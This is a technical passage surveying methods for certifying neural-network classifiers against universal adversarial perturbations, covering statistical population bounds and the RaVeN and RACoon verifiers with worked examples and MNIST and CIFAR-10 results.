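An exact calculation gives a stronger guarantee than either. At the fixed δ*, the number of correctly classified inputs follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact confidence bound for a proportion, applies to the certified count. If a verifier certifies all of 20 inputs, this bound guarantees 89% accuracy on the population at 90% confidence, where Theorem 2 guarantees 72%. For a certificate of 882 out of 1,000, it gives about 86.8%, roughly two points above the published figure. Computing the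 bound requires no further verification.

More recent work takes the same step from sample to population for a different threat. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers perturbations drawn at random, independently of the input, instead of ones that an attacker chooses. If s of m independently drawn examples have a per-example certificate, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − ψ, a bound of

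(1 − φ) · max{0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m))}

on the probability of a correct result for a new example under a random perturbation. The factor 1 − φ allows for the per-example guarantee being probabilistic too. With 1,000 examples and ψ = 0.1, the square root is about 0.039. A bound of this kind gives no protection against the worst shared δ, which a random draw may almost never hit.

### Larger batches have higher worst-case accuracy

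Enlarging the batch reduces the slack but also tends to raise the certificate. Zeng and colleagues observe this in their experiments but do not prove it. The proof here uses only the definition of worst-case UAP accuracy.

Take a batch of k + 1 inputs and leave out each input in turn. This produces k + 1 smaller batches of k inputs, and each input appears in exactly k of them. At any fixed δ, the accuracy on the full batch therefore equals the average of the accuracies on the smaller batches. Now let δ be the worst perturbation for the full batch. On each smaller batch, the accuracy at this δ is at least that batch's own worst case. Hence

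worst case on k + 1 inputs ≥ average worst case on the k + 1 smaller batches

If the inputs are random, each smaller batch is a random batch of size k. Taking expectations on both sides shows that the expected worst-case UAP accuracy never falls as k grows.

At k = 1, each batch has only one input, so the expected worst-case accuracy equals the per-input robust accuracy over the population. For any k, the worst-case accuracy on a batch is at most the batch's accuracy at δ*. Averaged over batches, that accuracy is U(δ*), the population's worst-case accuracy, so the expected worst-case accuracy on a batch never exceeds U(δ*).

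In the three-input example, each input alone has a worst case of 0. The worst case is 1/2 for the first and second inputs together, 1/2 for the second and third, and 0 for the first and third, so the average over pairs is 1/3. The worst case for all three together is also 1/3, so the whole gain comes from increasing the batch size from one to two.

The same argument applies to certificates from the input-layer formulation, because its linear bounds for one input don't depend on the other inputs in the batch. Its expected lead over per-input certification should therefore never shrink as k grows. Banerjee and Singh's results fit this well. As on the naturally trained MNIST network, the lead grew on the other four MNIST networks they tested at several batch sizes, both from 20 to 30 images and from 30 to 50. It rose from 5 points to 11 on a network trained with DiffAI, a certified training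 method, and from 0 to 1, the smallest change, on a network trained with COLT, another such method. On CIFAR-10, the lead was larger at 25 images than at 15 on all five networks, though on two of them it fell by a point or less between 20 and 25. Such small drops are unsurprising because these figures are averages over random batches.

The jump is larger in Zeng and colleagues' example. For the same type of network at the same ε, the certificate was 78.67% with 100 images and about 88.2% with 1,000. Subtracting the slack gives population bounds of about 67% and 84.73%. Slightly more than half of this increase comes from the higher certificate and the rest from the smaller slack. Some of the increase may be chance, since the 100-image result had a standard deviation of 3.68 points across three runs.

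### Averaging over many batches

Certifying many small batches takes much less computation than certifying a single large one, and averaging the results also gives a valid bound. Xu and Singh (2024) prove the bound for a finite dataset in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. Suppose the dataset is split into batches of equal size, and δ is the worst perturbation for the whole dataset. The worst perturbation for each batch does at least as much damage there as δ does, so the average of the batches' worst-case accuracies is at most the worst-case accuracy on the whole dataset. Xu and Singh also note that batches of one input give per-input verification.

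Combining their argument with step 3 gives a bound for the population, also derived here. Draw m disjoint batches of k independent inputs. Each certificate is at most its batch's accuracy at the same δ*, so the mean certificate is at most the accuracy at δ* on all mk inputs together. With probability at least 1 − ξ, that accuracy exceeds U(δ*) by no more than the slack for mk inputs. Therefore

U(δ) ≥ mean of the m certificates − t*(ξ, mk) for every δ in the ε-ball

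Ten batches of 50 have a slack of about 0.05, the same as one batch of 500, whereas a single batch of 50 has a slack of 0.17.

Banerjee and Singh's published bounds are valid but far lower than necessary, because they applied Theorem 2 to averages over ten batches but subtracted the slack for only one batch. On the naturally trained MNIST network, the input-layer formulation certified 48% on average with batches of 20. They subtracted 27.5 points and reported a population bound of 20.5%. If the ten batches are independent draws, the slack for all 200 images is 8 points, and the same certificates prove a bound of 40%. Under the same assumption, the reported bound for batches of 50 rises from 33.4% to about 45%.

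For a fixed total number of images, the slack is the same however they are divided into batches, so larger batches can only help the expected result, and computing time limits their size. At the solving times that Banerjee and Singh measured on this network, certifying 500 images would take roughly a minute in batches of 20 and a little over five minutes in batches of 50. Batches of 50 seem worth the extra time here, but a single batch of 500 might never finish.

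Xu and Singh use sets of only 5 images and average over the entire test set, which took about 11 hours per network for CIFAR-10. The average is a certified bound for the 10,000 test images, with no statistical error. Extending it to the whole distribution at 90% confidence weakens it by about one percentage point. Because the sets are so small, most of the remaining loss of precision probably comes from conflicts between images that are never in the same set.

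A tighter verifier, such as the branch-and-bound method of Suresh and colleagues, can raise the individual certificates, but it cannot reduce the slack.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The 90% refers to the draw of the batch, so it doesn't mean that an attack has a 10% chance of success. If the batch is typical, the bound holds for every δ at once, even against an attacker who has seen the batch and knows the network. The bound may fail for the rare unrepresentative batch, and we can't tell from the certificate whether we have drawn one.

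The inputs must be independent of each other and of the network. A thousand consecutive frames from one video carry far less information than a thousand separate photographs, so t* would be too small for them. Images used to train the network or to choose between versions of it are also unsuitable, because the network may do better on them than on new images.

Certifying several networks also requires a correction, even with fresh images. With five networks at ξ = 0.1 each, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 50%. Using ξ = 0.02 for each keeps that chance to at most 10%, and with 1,000 images the slack grows from 0.035 to about 0.046.

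The bound applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the batch. If it was computed from MNIST test images, it applies to digits collected in the same way, but not to digits photographed on a phone. The ε-ball doesn't cover a change of camera or lighting, which usually alters pixels by more than ε, and by different amounts in different images.

Finally, some evaluations leave out inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, so their bound applies only to inputs that it classifies correctly when clean. Multiplying this conditional bound by the clean accuracy gives a bound for all inputs. If the clean accuracy is 95% and the conditional bound is 80%, at least 76% of all inputs remain correctly classified under any δ in the ball. The clean accuracy is usually estimated from a sample too, so a strict guarantee needs a lower confidence bound on it, with part of ξ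 allocated to that bound.

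## RaVeN: tracking differences between executions at every layer

The input-layer formulation loses accuracy because its program doesn't connect the hidden layers of different executions. RaVeN (Relational Verifier of Neural Networks), which Banerjee and colleagues presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI in 2024, adds these connections. If an attacker adds the same δ to two inputs a and b, the perturbed inputs differ by a − b, whatever δ is. Using this fact, RaVeN computes limits on how far apart the two executions can be at every neuron, layer by layer, and adds these limits to the program that searches for the worst δ.

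*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) had already placed difference variables between two copies of a network at every hidden neuron, but to certify global robustness, which compares similar inputs. In a UAP problem, the inputs can be very different images from different classes, and we want to know how many of them a single δ can make the network misclassify.

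### How a difference passes through a layer

Take one neuron and write x_a and x_b for its values in the two executions. If the neuron belongs to an affine layer, it computes a weighted sum of the neurons y₁, …, y_n in the layer before and adds a constant. The constant is the same in both executions, so it cancels when we subtract:

x_a − x_b = w₁ · (difference in y₁) + … + w_n · (difference in y_n)

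This step is exact. In the first layer, the differences on the right are the fixed differences between the two original inputs, so x_a − x_b is also fixed, even though x_a and x_b may each vary widely with δ.

Differences become uncertain at the ReLU. Let d be the difference between the two copies before the ReLU and D the difference after it. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart, which gives three rules:

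- If d is never negative, then 0 ≤ D ≤ d.
- If d is never positive, then d ≤ D ≤ 0.
- If d can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

For instance, if d is always 0, D must also be 0, so the solver can no longer use different outputs for a neuron that received the same input in both executions.

The rule for differences of either sign is the loosest. With l = −9 and u = 6, it allows any D from −3.6 to 3.6 when d = 0, although the true D is 0. Fukuda and colleagues trace this rule to the 2022 work on global robustness, whereas Banerjee and colleagues count the rules based on the sign of d among RaVeN's improvements over that work.

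RaVeN also uses what it can prove about each execution separately. If the ReLU is on in both executions for every δ in the ball, D equals d. If it is off in both, D is 0, and if it is on for a and off for b, D equals x_a. When the ReLU is undecided in at least one execution, RaVeN encloses it there between two lines as usual and subtracts one execution's bounds from the other's.

The ReLU rules need only a small change for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. If the function's slope stays between s and t over the range in question, then sd ≤ D ≤ td when d is never negative, and td ≤ D ≤ sd when d is negative. Setting s = 0 and t = 1 gives the ReLU rules, because the ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1.

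### Twelve bounds for every pair of neurons

RaVeN stores its results in a format called DiffPoly. For each neuron and each pair of executions, DiffPoly records bounds on the neuron's value in each execution, x_a and x_b, and on the difference x_a − x_b. Each quantity has concrete lower and upper bounds, which are numbers, and symbolic lower and upper bounds, which are linear functions of earlier neurons. The symbolic bounds on x_a − x_b may use earlier neurons' values from either execution and the differences between those values.

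RaVeN keeps symbolic bounds on the differences because numeric ranges alone don't record how the neurons' differences are related. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have the same difference e between executions, and e can be anything from 0 to 6. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other, its own difference is e − e = 0. A verifier that had kept only the ranges would get −6 to 6. RaVeN also needs concrete bounds, because the possible range of the difference d determines which ReLU rule applies.

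DiffPoly combines two older formats. The Zone domain, from the analysis of ordinary programs, records only numerical limits on the difference between two variables. DeepPoly, a format for neural networks, records symbolic bounds on each neuron but does not track differences. In principle, DiffPoly could track any linear combination of the executions, such as their sum, but Banerjee and colleagues chose differences because the difference between the inputs has known limits in the properties they study.

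To turn a symbolic bound into a number, RaVeN works backwards through the network, as ordinary linear bound methods do. It replaces each neuron or difference with its symbolic bound in terms of an earlier layer, evaluates the result at every stage, and keeps the tightest bound. An existing per-input verifier provides the ranges of x_a and x_b. This is usually DeepZ, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines.

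A ReLU step often produces two valid symbolic bounds, one from the sign of d and one from the separate bounds on the two copies. DiffPoly keeps only the one with the better concrete value, because backward substitution would require too much computation if it kept every bound.

### The layer-by-layer program

The bounds then go into a mixed-integer linear program. Where the input-layer formulation gives the solver one finished linear function of δ for each margin, RaVeN gives every neuron in every execution its own continuous variable. The constraints are

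1. every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε, and each execution's input is its original input plus δ,
2. each affine layer is an exact equation,
3. each ReLU output lies between its linear bounds,
4. for every pair of executions, the difference at each neuron obeys the DiffPoly bounds.

The program includes all the valid bounds, even those that DiffPoly discarded during its analysis. These constraints hold for every δ in the ball, so the real worst case satisfies them and the program's minimum can't exceed it.

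As in the input-layer formulation, the integer variables only encode which inputs remain correctly classified. There are k(K + 1) of them for k inputs and K classes, or 55 for five images and ten classes. The hidden layers add many continuous variables but no integer ones. Continuous variables are much easier for the solver, but they still add to its running time.

RaVeN changes the input-layer formulation in two ways. It keeps the hidden neurons in the program, and it relates different executions at those neurons. Banerjee and colleagues' example shows what each change contributes.

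### A network with two hidden neurons

The network has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and two hidden neurons:

- p = i₁ − i₂
- q = −2i₁ + i₂

Write P and Q for ReLU(p) and ReLU(q). The score of class 1 is P − Q and the score of class 2 is Q − P. Input A = (14, 11) belongs to class 1 and input B = (11, 14) to class 2, so their margins are

- 2(P − Q) for A,
- 2(Q − P) for B.

The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 6. Input B has a margin of exactly 0 even without a perturbation, and in this example a tie counts as correct. Two perturbations at opposite corners of the ball have these effects:

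| δ | A + δ | Margin of A | B + δ | Margin of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (14, 11) | 6 | (11, 14) | 0 |
| (−6, 6) | (8, 17) | −2 | (5, 20) | 20 |
| (6, −6) | (20, 5) | 30 | (17, 8) | −18 |

For example, at δ = (−6, 6) input A becomes (8, 17), which gives p = −9 and q = 1. Then P = 0, Q = 1 and the margin is −2. This perturbation flips only A, and (6, −6) flips only B. A per-input verifier can't certify either input, because each has a perturbation that flips it.

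No single δ flips both, and the differences give a short proof. The inputs differ by A − B = (3, −3), so p is always larger for A than for B, by 3 + 3 = 6, and q is always smaller for A, by 6 + 3 = 9. A ReLU keeps the order, so P is at least as large for A as for B, and Q is at most as large. Now add the two margins:

2(P_A − Q_A) + 2(Q_B − P_B) = 2(P_A − P_B) + 2(Q_B − Q_A) ≥ 0

Two negative margins can't sum to zero or more, so the network always classifies at least one input correctly. The proof doesn't depend on the size of δ, so no shared perturbation, however large, can make this network misclassify both inputs.

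**Separate bounds.** For A, p can range from −9 to 15 and q from −35 to 1. For B, p can range from −15 to 9 and q from −26 to 10. DeepZ's lines then give the linear bounds

- margin of A ≥ 2.75 + 1.361δ₁ − 1.306δ₂
- margin of B ≥ −13.444 − 1.861δ₁ + 1.306δ₂

Their minima over the ball are −13.25 for A and −32.44 for B. Banerjee and colleagues print −31.44 for B, which seems to be a mistake because their result for the input-layer formulation fits only −32.44. Both minima are negative, so the bounds certify neither input.

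The input-layer formulation can rule out a common perturbation, a single δ that flips both inputs, only if the larger of the two bounds is at least 0 at every δ. The program minimizes this larger bound over δ. The minimum is −5.306, near δ = (−0.16, 6), where the two bounds are equal. This is much better than −13.25 but still negative, so the program can't rule out a common perturbation.

**Layerwise constraints.** With the hidden neurons in the program, the solver can use several lines for each ReLU at once. DeepZ's lower line for P in the first execution is 0.625p, which is negative whenever p is. The layerwise program requires both P ≥ 0 and P ≥ p, so P can't fall below the true ReLU. The optimum rises to −1.564, near δ = (−6, −1.84), where the solver uses these values:

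| | P | Q | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 0.78 | −1.564 |
| Input B | 2.94 | 2.16 | −1.564 |

At this δ, the real network has Q = 0 for A and P = 0 for B. The solver can assign them higher values because the upper line of each ReLU allows it.

**Difference constraints.** Since p is always 6 larger for A, the first ReLU rule gives 0 ≤ P_A − P_B ≤ 6. Likewise, −9 ≤ Q_A − Q_B ≤ 0. The values in the table break the first constraint, because P is 2.94 smaller for A than for B. Once the constraints are in the program, the proof above applies to every solution, and the optimum is 0. No method could get a higher value, since at δ = (0, 6) all four ReLUs are off and both margins are 0. RaVeN therefore certifies the true worst-case UAP accuracy, 1/2.

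The upper limit of 6 also shows the advantage of tracking differences directly. The separate bounds allow P_A to be as high as 15 and P_B as low as −5.625, a difference of 20.625.

RaVeN doesn't recover every loss of this kind. Like the input-layer formulation, it fails on the network with the margin 1.4 − ReLU(2x − 9) − ReLU(−2x − 9). Each neuron is off in one of the two executions, so its difference is its output in the other. Bounding that difference therefore adds nothing to the program, and both margins can still be −0.1 at δ = 0. Splitting into cases by whether each neuron is on or off would solve this example. Difference constraints help most when the same neuron is undecided in both executions.

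### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Banerjee and colleagues tested four convolutional networks on each dataset, all trained with certified training methods. They verified batches of 5 random images, repeated this 20 times and averaged the certified UAP accuracies. All methods started from DeepZ's bounds, and the solver had at most five minutes per program.

RaVeN improves on per-input certification far more than the input-layer formulation does. On IBP-Small, a CIFAR-10 network with about 60,000 parameters, the input-layer formulation never improved on per-input certification by more than 1 point. RaVeN certified at least 25 points more than either method at every ε tested, and 38 points more at ε = 4.5/255. On the MNIST version of the network, RaVeN's largest lead was 53 points, at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255).

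At ε = 8/255, both older methods certified almost nothing on the CIFAR-10 network. With the same images, network and DeepZ ranges, the layerwise program certified 15% without difference constraints and 37% with them, so more than half of the certificate comes from relating the executions in the hidden layers.

The comparison with per-input certification is less clear, because DeepZ is a fast but fairly loose verifier. Per-input verifiers that split cases certify up to 25% on the same network at the same ε, so DeepZ's looseness explains much of what it misses, rather than its failure to account for shared perturbations. RaVeN therefore still leads a strong per-input method, but by much less than it leads DeepZ.

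At 37%, RaVeN also guaranteed an average of fewer than two correct images per batch of five. If the 100 images were independent draws, the averaging argument for whole distributions gives a population bound of about 25% at 90% confidence. Larger batches could give a better bound, but they would take much longer to verify.

### How many digits one distortion can change

The same method applies to a classifier that reads a binary string from separate images of 0s and 1s, all distorted by the same perturbation. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The worst-case Hamming distance is therefore the largest number of digits that any δ in the ball can cause the classifier to misread. Banerjee, Xu and Singh point out in *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a faulty input device can distort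 every image in the same way, even without an attacker.

For a string of k digits,

worst-case Hamming distance = k · (1 − worst-case UAP accuracy)

so this is the k-UAP problem with errors counted instead of correct answers. A verifier now proves an upper bound, and lower numbers are better.

Banerjee and colleagues adversarially trained small fully connected networks, with 200 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell 0s from 1s, and tested them on strings of 20 digits. For the ReLU network at ε = 0.25, RaVeN proved that a shared perturbation changes at most 10 digits on average over the strings tested. For the tanh network at ε = 0.3, RaVeN's bound was 15. Per-input certification gave 20, which rules out nothing because each string has only 20 digits, and the input-layer formulation gave 19.85.

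The sigmoid network gives the clearest evidence for difference tracking. On that network, the layerwise program alone did no better than the older methods, and RaVeN outperformed them only after the difference constraints were added. Banerjee and Singh later tested RACoon on the same property, and it lowered the bound by up to 8 digits compared with the input-layer formulation.

For some properties, the difference bounds are enough without solving an optimization program. For example, a house-price model is monotonic in the number of rooms if adding a room never lowers the predicted price. To check this, DiffPoly compares two executions whose inputs differ only in that feature. If its lower bound on the difference between the two prices is zero or more, the property holds. On a network trained on the Boston Housing dataset, DiffPoly verified 95 or 96 of 98 test inputs, depending on ε, in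 0.02 seconds on average. An earlier method by Xingchao Liu and colleagues verified all 98 in 0.25 seconds.

### Computing time

The table gives the average time in seconds for a batch of five CIFAR-10 images. The last column shows how much of RaVeN's time the solver took.

| Network | Parameters | Per-input | Input-layer | RaVeN | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-Small | 60,000 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 8.39 | 5.03 |
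| ConvSmall | 80,000 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12.59 | 6.61 |
| IBP | 2.2 million | 36.44 | 36.56 | 200.16 | 161.66 |
| ConvBig | 2.5 million | 16.19 | 16.29 | 185.05 | 161.63 |

On the MNIST networks, RaVeN took between 2 and 23 seconds. More time wouldn't help the two older methods, because they had already solved their own problems completely.

In the worst case, the difference analysis takes time proportional to k²n³ for k inputs and a network with n neurons. The backward substitution for one neuron may pass through n symbolic bounds with up to n terms each, so it can take n² steps per neuron and n³ for the whole network. RaVeN repeats this for every pair of executions. Five images form 10 pairs, and 100 images form 4,950. The pairs are independent, so RaVeN could analyze them in parallel, but the published version handles them one at a time.

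The solver took most of the running time in these experiments. On ConvBig it took 162 of the 185 seconds, the per-input bounds took 16, and everything else, including the difference analysis, took about 7. Larger batches would slow the solver down, because each pair of executions adds difference constraints for every neuron.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, a method by Fukuda and colleagues, avoids RaVeN's loosest ReLU rule by splitting cases on the sign of d. The tighter rules then apply, and at d = 0 they require D to be 0, instead of the range −3.6 to 3.6 allowed in the earlier example. SABRE chooses the next neuron to split by estimating how much each candidate would tighten the final bound.

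On 817 global-robustness problems, from aircraft collision avoidance to traffic signs, RaVeN without splitting solved 115, and splitting on differences solved another 204 within the time limit. On CIFAR-10, however, splitting on differences solved only 23 additional problems, while two versions that split on whether a single ReLU is on or off solved 28 and 31. It did worst of the three at the smallest distance between the inputs and best at the largest.

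The gain might be smaller for UAPs. Because the perturbation is shared, every difference in the first hidden layer is a fixed number with a known sign, so there is nothing to split until later layers. In global robustness, the difference between the two inputs can have either sign, so the loosest rule already matters in the first hidden layer.

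## RACoon: choosing the linear bounds of several executions together

RaVeN puts every hidden neuron into its program, so the program grows with the network. RACoon, which Banerjee and Singh presented at ICML in 2024, keeps the small program of the input-layer formulation and improves its linear bounds. It chooses the lower lines of the ReLUs for several inputs at once, so that the inputs' bounds together rule out a common perturbation.

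### The best slope for one input can be wrong for a pair

For an undecided ReLU with input z, the line αz is a valid lower bound for any slope α from 0 to 1, and verifiers often set α by a fixed rule. If z ranges from l to u, standard versions of the verifier CROWN use slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes. This choice keeps the area between the upper and lower lines small at each neuron. But the lines that fit each neuron best don't always give the best bound on the final margin, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes for activation functions in general.

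Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as adjustable parameters instead. Their method computes the minimum of the margin bound over the ε-ball, then moves the slopes in the direction that raises this minimum, keeping each slope between 0 and 1. The method is now called α-CROWN and is still in use, for example in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). But it tunes the slopes for one input at a time, which can be a mistake when the inputs share a perturbation.

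For example, let δ run from −1 to 1, and suppose that two inputs have the margins

- ReLU(2δ + 1) − δ − 0.6 for x₁, which flips when δ is between −0.6 and −0.4,
- 1.5 + 2δ for x₂, which flips when δ is at most −0.75.

No single δ flips both. The second margin is already a straight line, so only the slope for x₁'s ReLU is left to choose. As in the RaVeN example, the last column of the table gives the minimum over δ of the larger of the two bounds, and a positive value rules out a δ that flips both.

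| Slope α | Bound for x₁ | Minimum for x₁ alone | Minimum of the larger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 + δ | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | −0.6 − δ | −1.6 | 0.1 |

The fixed rule gives slope 1 because z ranges from −1 to 3, and tuning for x₁ alone gives 0.5. Slope 0 is the worst of the three for x₁ alone, but it is the only one that rules out a common perturbation. Its bound is exact for δ below −0.5, which includes every δ that flips x₂. Its errors elsewhere don't matter because x₂ is safe there.

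### From a linear program to a formula

Take n inputs, each with one rival class for now, and write the bound on the i-th margin as aᵢ·δ + bᵢ. For fixed slopes, a linear program finds the minimum in the last column:

minimise t, subject to aᵢ·δ + bᵢ ≤ t for every input i, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

For a given δ, the smallest allowed t is the largest of the n bounds, so the optimum t* is the minimum of this largest bound over the ball.

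The program is easy to solve while the slopes are fixed. Once the slopes are unknowns too, aᵢ and bᵢ change with them and the program is no longer linear. Banerjee and Singh therefore use its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem. Choose weights λ₁, …, λₙ that are not negative and add up to 1. The largest of n numbers is never below their weighted average, so at every δ

largest bound ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·δ + bᵢ) = (Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ)·δ + Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ

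The right-hand side is a single linear function of δ. Its minimum over the ball follows from the same formula as for a single input:

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁

So t* is at least G for any choice of weights, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best weights make G equal to t*. (Banerjee and Singh instead write Lᵢ for the coefficients and aᵢ for the constants.) In the example with slope 0, the weights 2/3 and 1/3 give a constant of −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1 and a coefficient of −2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so G = 0.1, as in the table.

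G is an explicit formula, so RACoon can differentiate it with respect to the weights and the slopes of all n inputs. It runs 20 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, to increase G.

Unlike the per-input formula, b − ε‖a‖₁, this one adds the coefficients of different inputs before taking absolute values. Suppose one pixel has the coefficient 3 in the first input's bound and −3 in the second's. A per-input verifier subtracts 3ε from each bound. With equal weights, the two coefficients cancel and nothing is subtracted for that pixel, because changing it to lower one bound raises the other by the same amount. Putting all the weight on one input gives that input's individual minimum, so the best joint value is never lower than the best individual one.

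### The three inputs again

The three-input example from the start had the bounds 0.5 + δ, 0.5 − δ and 0.2 + 0.5δ, with ε = 1. These bounds are exact, so only the weights are left to choose.

The first and second inputs each give G = −0.5 alone, but weighting them equally cancels their coefficients and gives G = 0.5, so no single perturbation δ flips both. For the second and third inputs, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel the coefficients −1 and 0.5 and give G = 0.3, so no single δ flips both of those either.

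For the first and third inputs, both coefficients are positive, so they don't cancel. With weight λ on the first input, G = −0.3 − 0.2λ, so the best value is −0.3, with all the weight on the third. A negative value is correct because this pair has a common perturbation.

### Stopping early is safe

Gradient methods don't always find the best slopes and weights, which can cause a proof to be missed but can't make one unsound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid linear bound, and any weights that add up to 1 give an average no larger than the largest bound. The proof is therefore complete if G is positive at any step.

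Banerjee and Singh compared joint and individual tuning on one random pair of images for each of four networks. Joint tuning gave a higher value at every step and proved in all four cases that no common perturbation exists, which individual tuning failed to do. Adding the linear program to the individually tuned bounds didn't change this. For one MNIST pair, it raised their value from −0.2 to −0.05, which is still negative. Four pairs are too few to show how often this happens, but they confirm that the effect in the small example also occurs in real networks.

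### How this compares with RaVeN's constraints

RACoon's final program contains no variables for hidden neurons and no constraints on the differences between them. The executions influence each other only through the choice of slopes, which limits what RACoon can prove.

Xu and colleagues note that, for a single input, the best slopes give the same value as a linear program that keeps the hidden neurons as variables, provided both use the same ranges for those neurons. The same duality argument works for several inputs with one rival class each, so jointly optimal slopes match RaVeN's layerwise program without its difference constraints. Both reach −1.564 on the two-neuron network that illustrated RaVeN, where only the difference constraints ruled out a common perturbation.

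RACoon also fails on the network with the margin 1.4 − ReLU(2x − 9) − ReLU(−2x − 9). Both ReLUs are subtracted, so the verifier needs their upper linear bounds, which have no adjustable slope. Banerjee and Singh left case splitting to later work, and RABBit, published the same year, uses it. In deeper networks, slope tuning has an advantage over a fixed layerwise program because it can also tighten the ranges of the hidden neurons.

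### Choosing which inputs to tune together

A batch of 20 images has 2²⁰ − 1 non-empty subsets, more than a million, so RACoon can't tune slopes for all of them. It narrows them down in three steps.

1. It runs an ordinary per-input verifier and sets aside the images that this verifier certifies.
2. It ranks the other images by their lowest margin bound and keeps the six that came closest to being certified.
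3. It tunes slopes for every subset of up to four of those six, which makes 56 subsets.

The rival classes also multiply the number of cases. An image is misclassified if any rival outscores the correct class, so a proof for four MNIST images with nine rivals each would have to cover 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. RACoon tunes its slopes for only one combination, which takes the rival with the lowest initial bound for each image. It then reuses each image's tuned slopes for that image's other rivals. The resulting bounds may be looser than if the slopes had been tuned for those rivals, but they are still valid.

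The mixed-integer program then combines the results. It has the same structure as in the input-layer formulation, except that a margin may have many linear bounds instead of one. Each of the six selected images belongs to 26 of the 56 subsets, so each of its margins can have 26 tuned bounds as well as the original. The margin must satisfy all of them, so the highest bound at each δ is the one that applies. The extra bounds are linear constraints and add no integer variables. Since the original bounds stay in the program, RACoon never certifies less than the input-layer formulation does with those bounds.

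The published limits of six images in the pool and four in a subset are a compromise between accuracy and time, though the subset limit seems to matter little. On the naturally trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, RACoon certified 33% both with subsets of up to four and with pairs alone, but using pairs alone took 3.7 seconds instead of 6.1. Extending the pool to seven images and using only pairs gave 34.5% in 5.1 seconds. On an adversarially trained network, going from pairs to subsets of up to four added one percentage point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from pairs of images that need conflicting perturbations.

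### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on the same 14 networks as the input-layer formulation, again in batches of 20 images for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The table compares per-input certification with fixed slopes, the input-layer formulation and RACoon. Its percentages are out of the images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. IBP stands for interval bound propagation.

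| Dataset | Network | Training | ε | Per-input % | Input-layer % | RACoon % | RACoon time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvSmall | Natural | 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 5.20 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | Adversarial | 0.10 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 4.33 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.13 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 3.98 |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | COLT | 0.15 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 85.5 | 2.68 |
| MNIST | IBPSmall | IBP | 0.13 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 89.0 | 2.01 |
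| MNIST | IBPMedium | IBP | 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 | 2.30 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.20 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 7.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | Natural | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 7.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | Adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 5.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | DiffAI | 8/255 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 7.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | COLT | 8/255 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 11.02 |
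| CIFAR-10 | IBPSmall | IBP | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 | 6.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | IBPMedium | IBP | 3/255 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 6.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | DiffAI | 3/255 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 11.92 |

RACoon improves on the input-layer formulation for every network, by about 10 points on average. The gains range from 3 points, on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, to 22 points, on IBPSmall for CIFAR-10.

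RACoon took 12 seconds for ten images on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters, whereas RaVeN took about 185 seconds for five images on a network of the same size. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in ε and perhaps in hardware. For these batch sizes, RACoon is slower than the input-layer formulation, which took between 1 and 3.5 seconds. With 50 images on the naturally trained MNIST network, RACoon is faster, taking 4 seconds while the input-layer formulation takes 32, because RACoon removes the certified images before it calls the solver.

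However, RACoon's lead in accuracy can shrink as the batch grows. On the same network, it fell from 6 points with 20 images to 3 with 30 and 1 with 50. The input-layer formulation finds more conflicts in a larger batch, while RACoon still tunes slopes for only six images. On the COLT-trained MNIST network, where fewer images need help, the lead barely changed.

### Why networks trained with interval bounds gain most

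RACoon's average lead over the input-layer formulation is 17 points on the four IBP-trained networks and 7 points on the other ten. Part of this is unrelated to shared perturbations. Banerjee and Singh also ran the parts of RACoon separately, which shows where the gains come from.

| Network | Fixed slopes % | Slopes tuned per input % | Slopes tuned jointly % | RACoon % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBPSmall, CIFAR-10 | 17 | 29 | 36 | 39 |
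| IBPMedium, CIFAR-10 | 46 | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| COLT, MNIST | 69 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| Natural, MNIST | 38.5 | 42.5 | 51 | 54 |
| Natural, CIFAR-10 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 58 |

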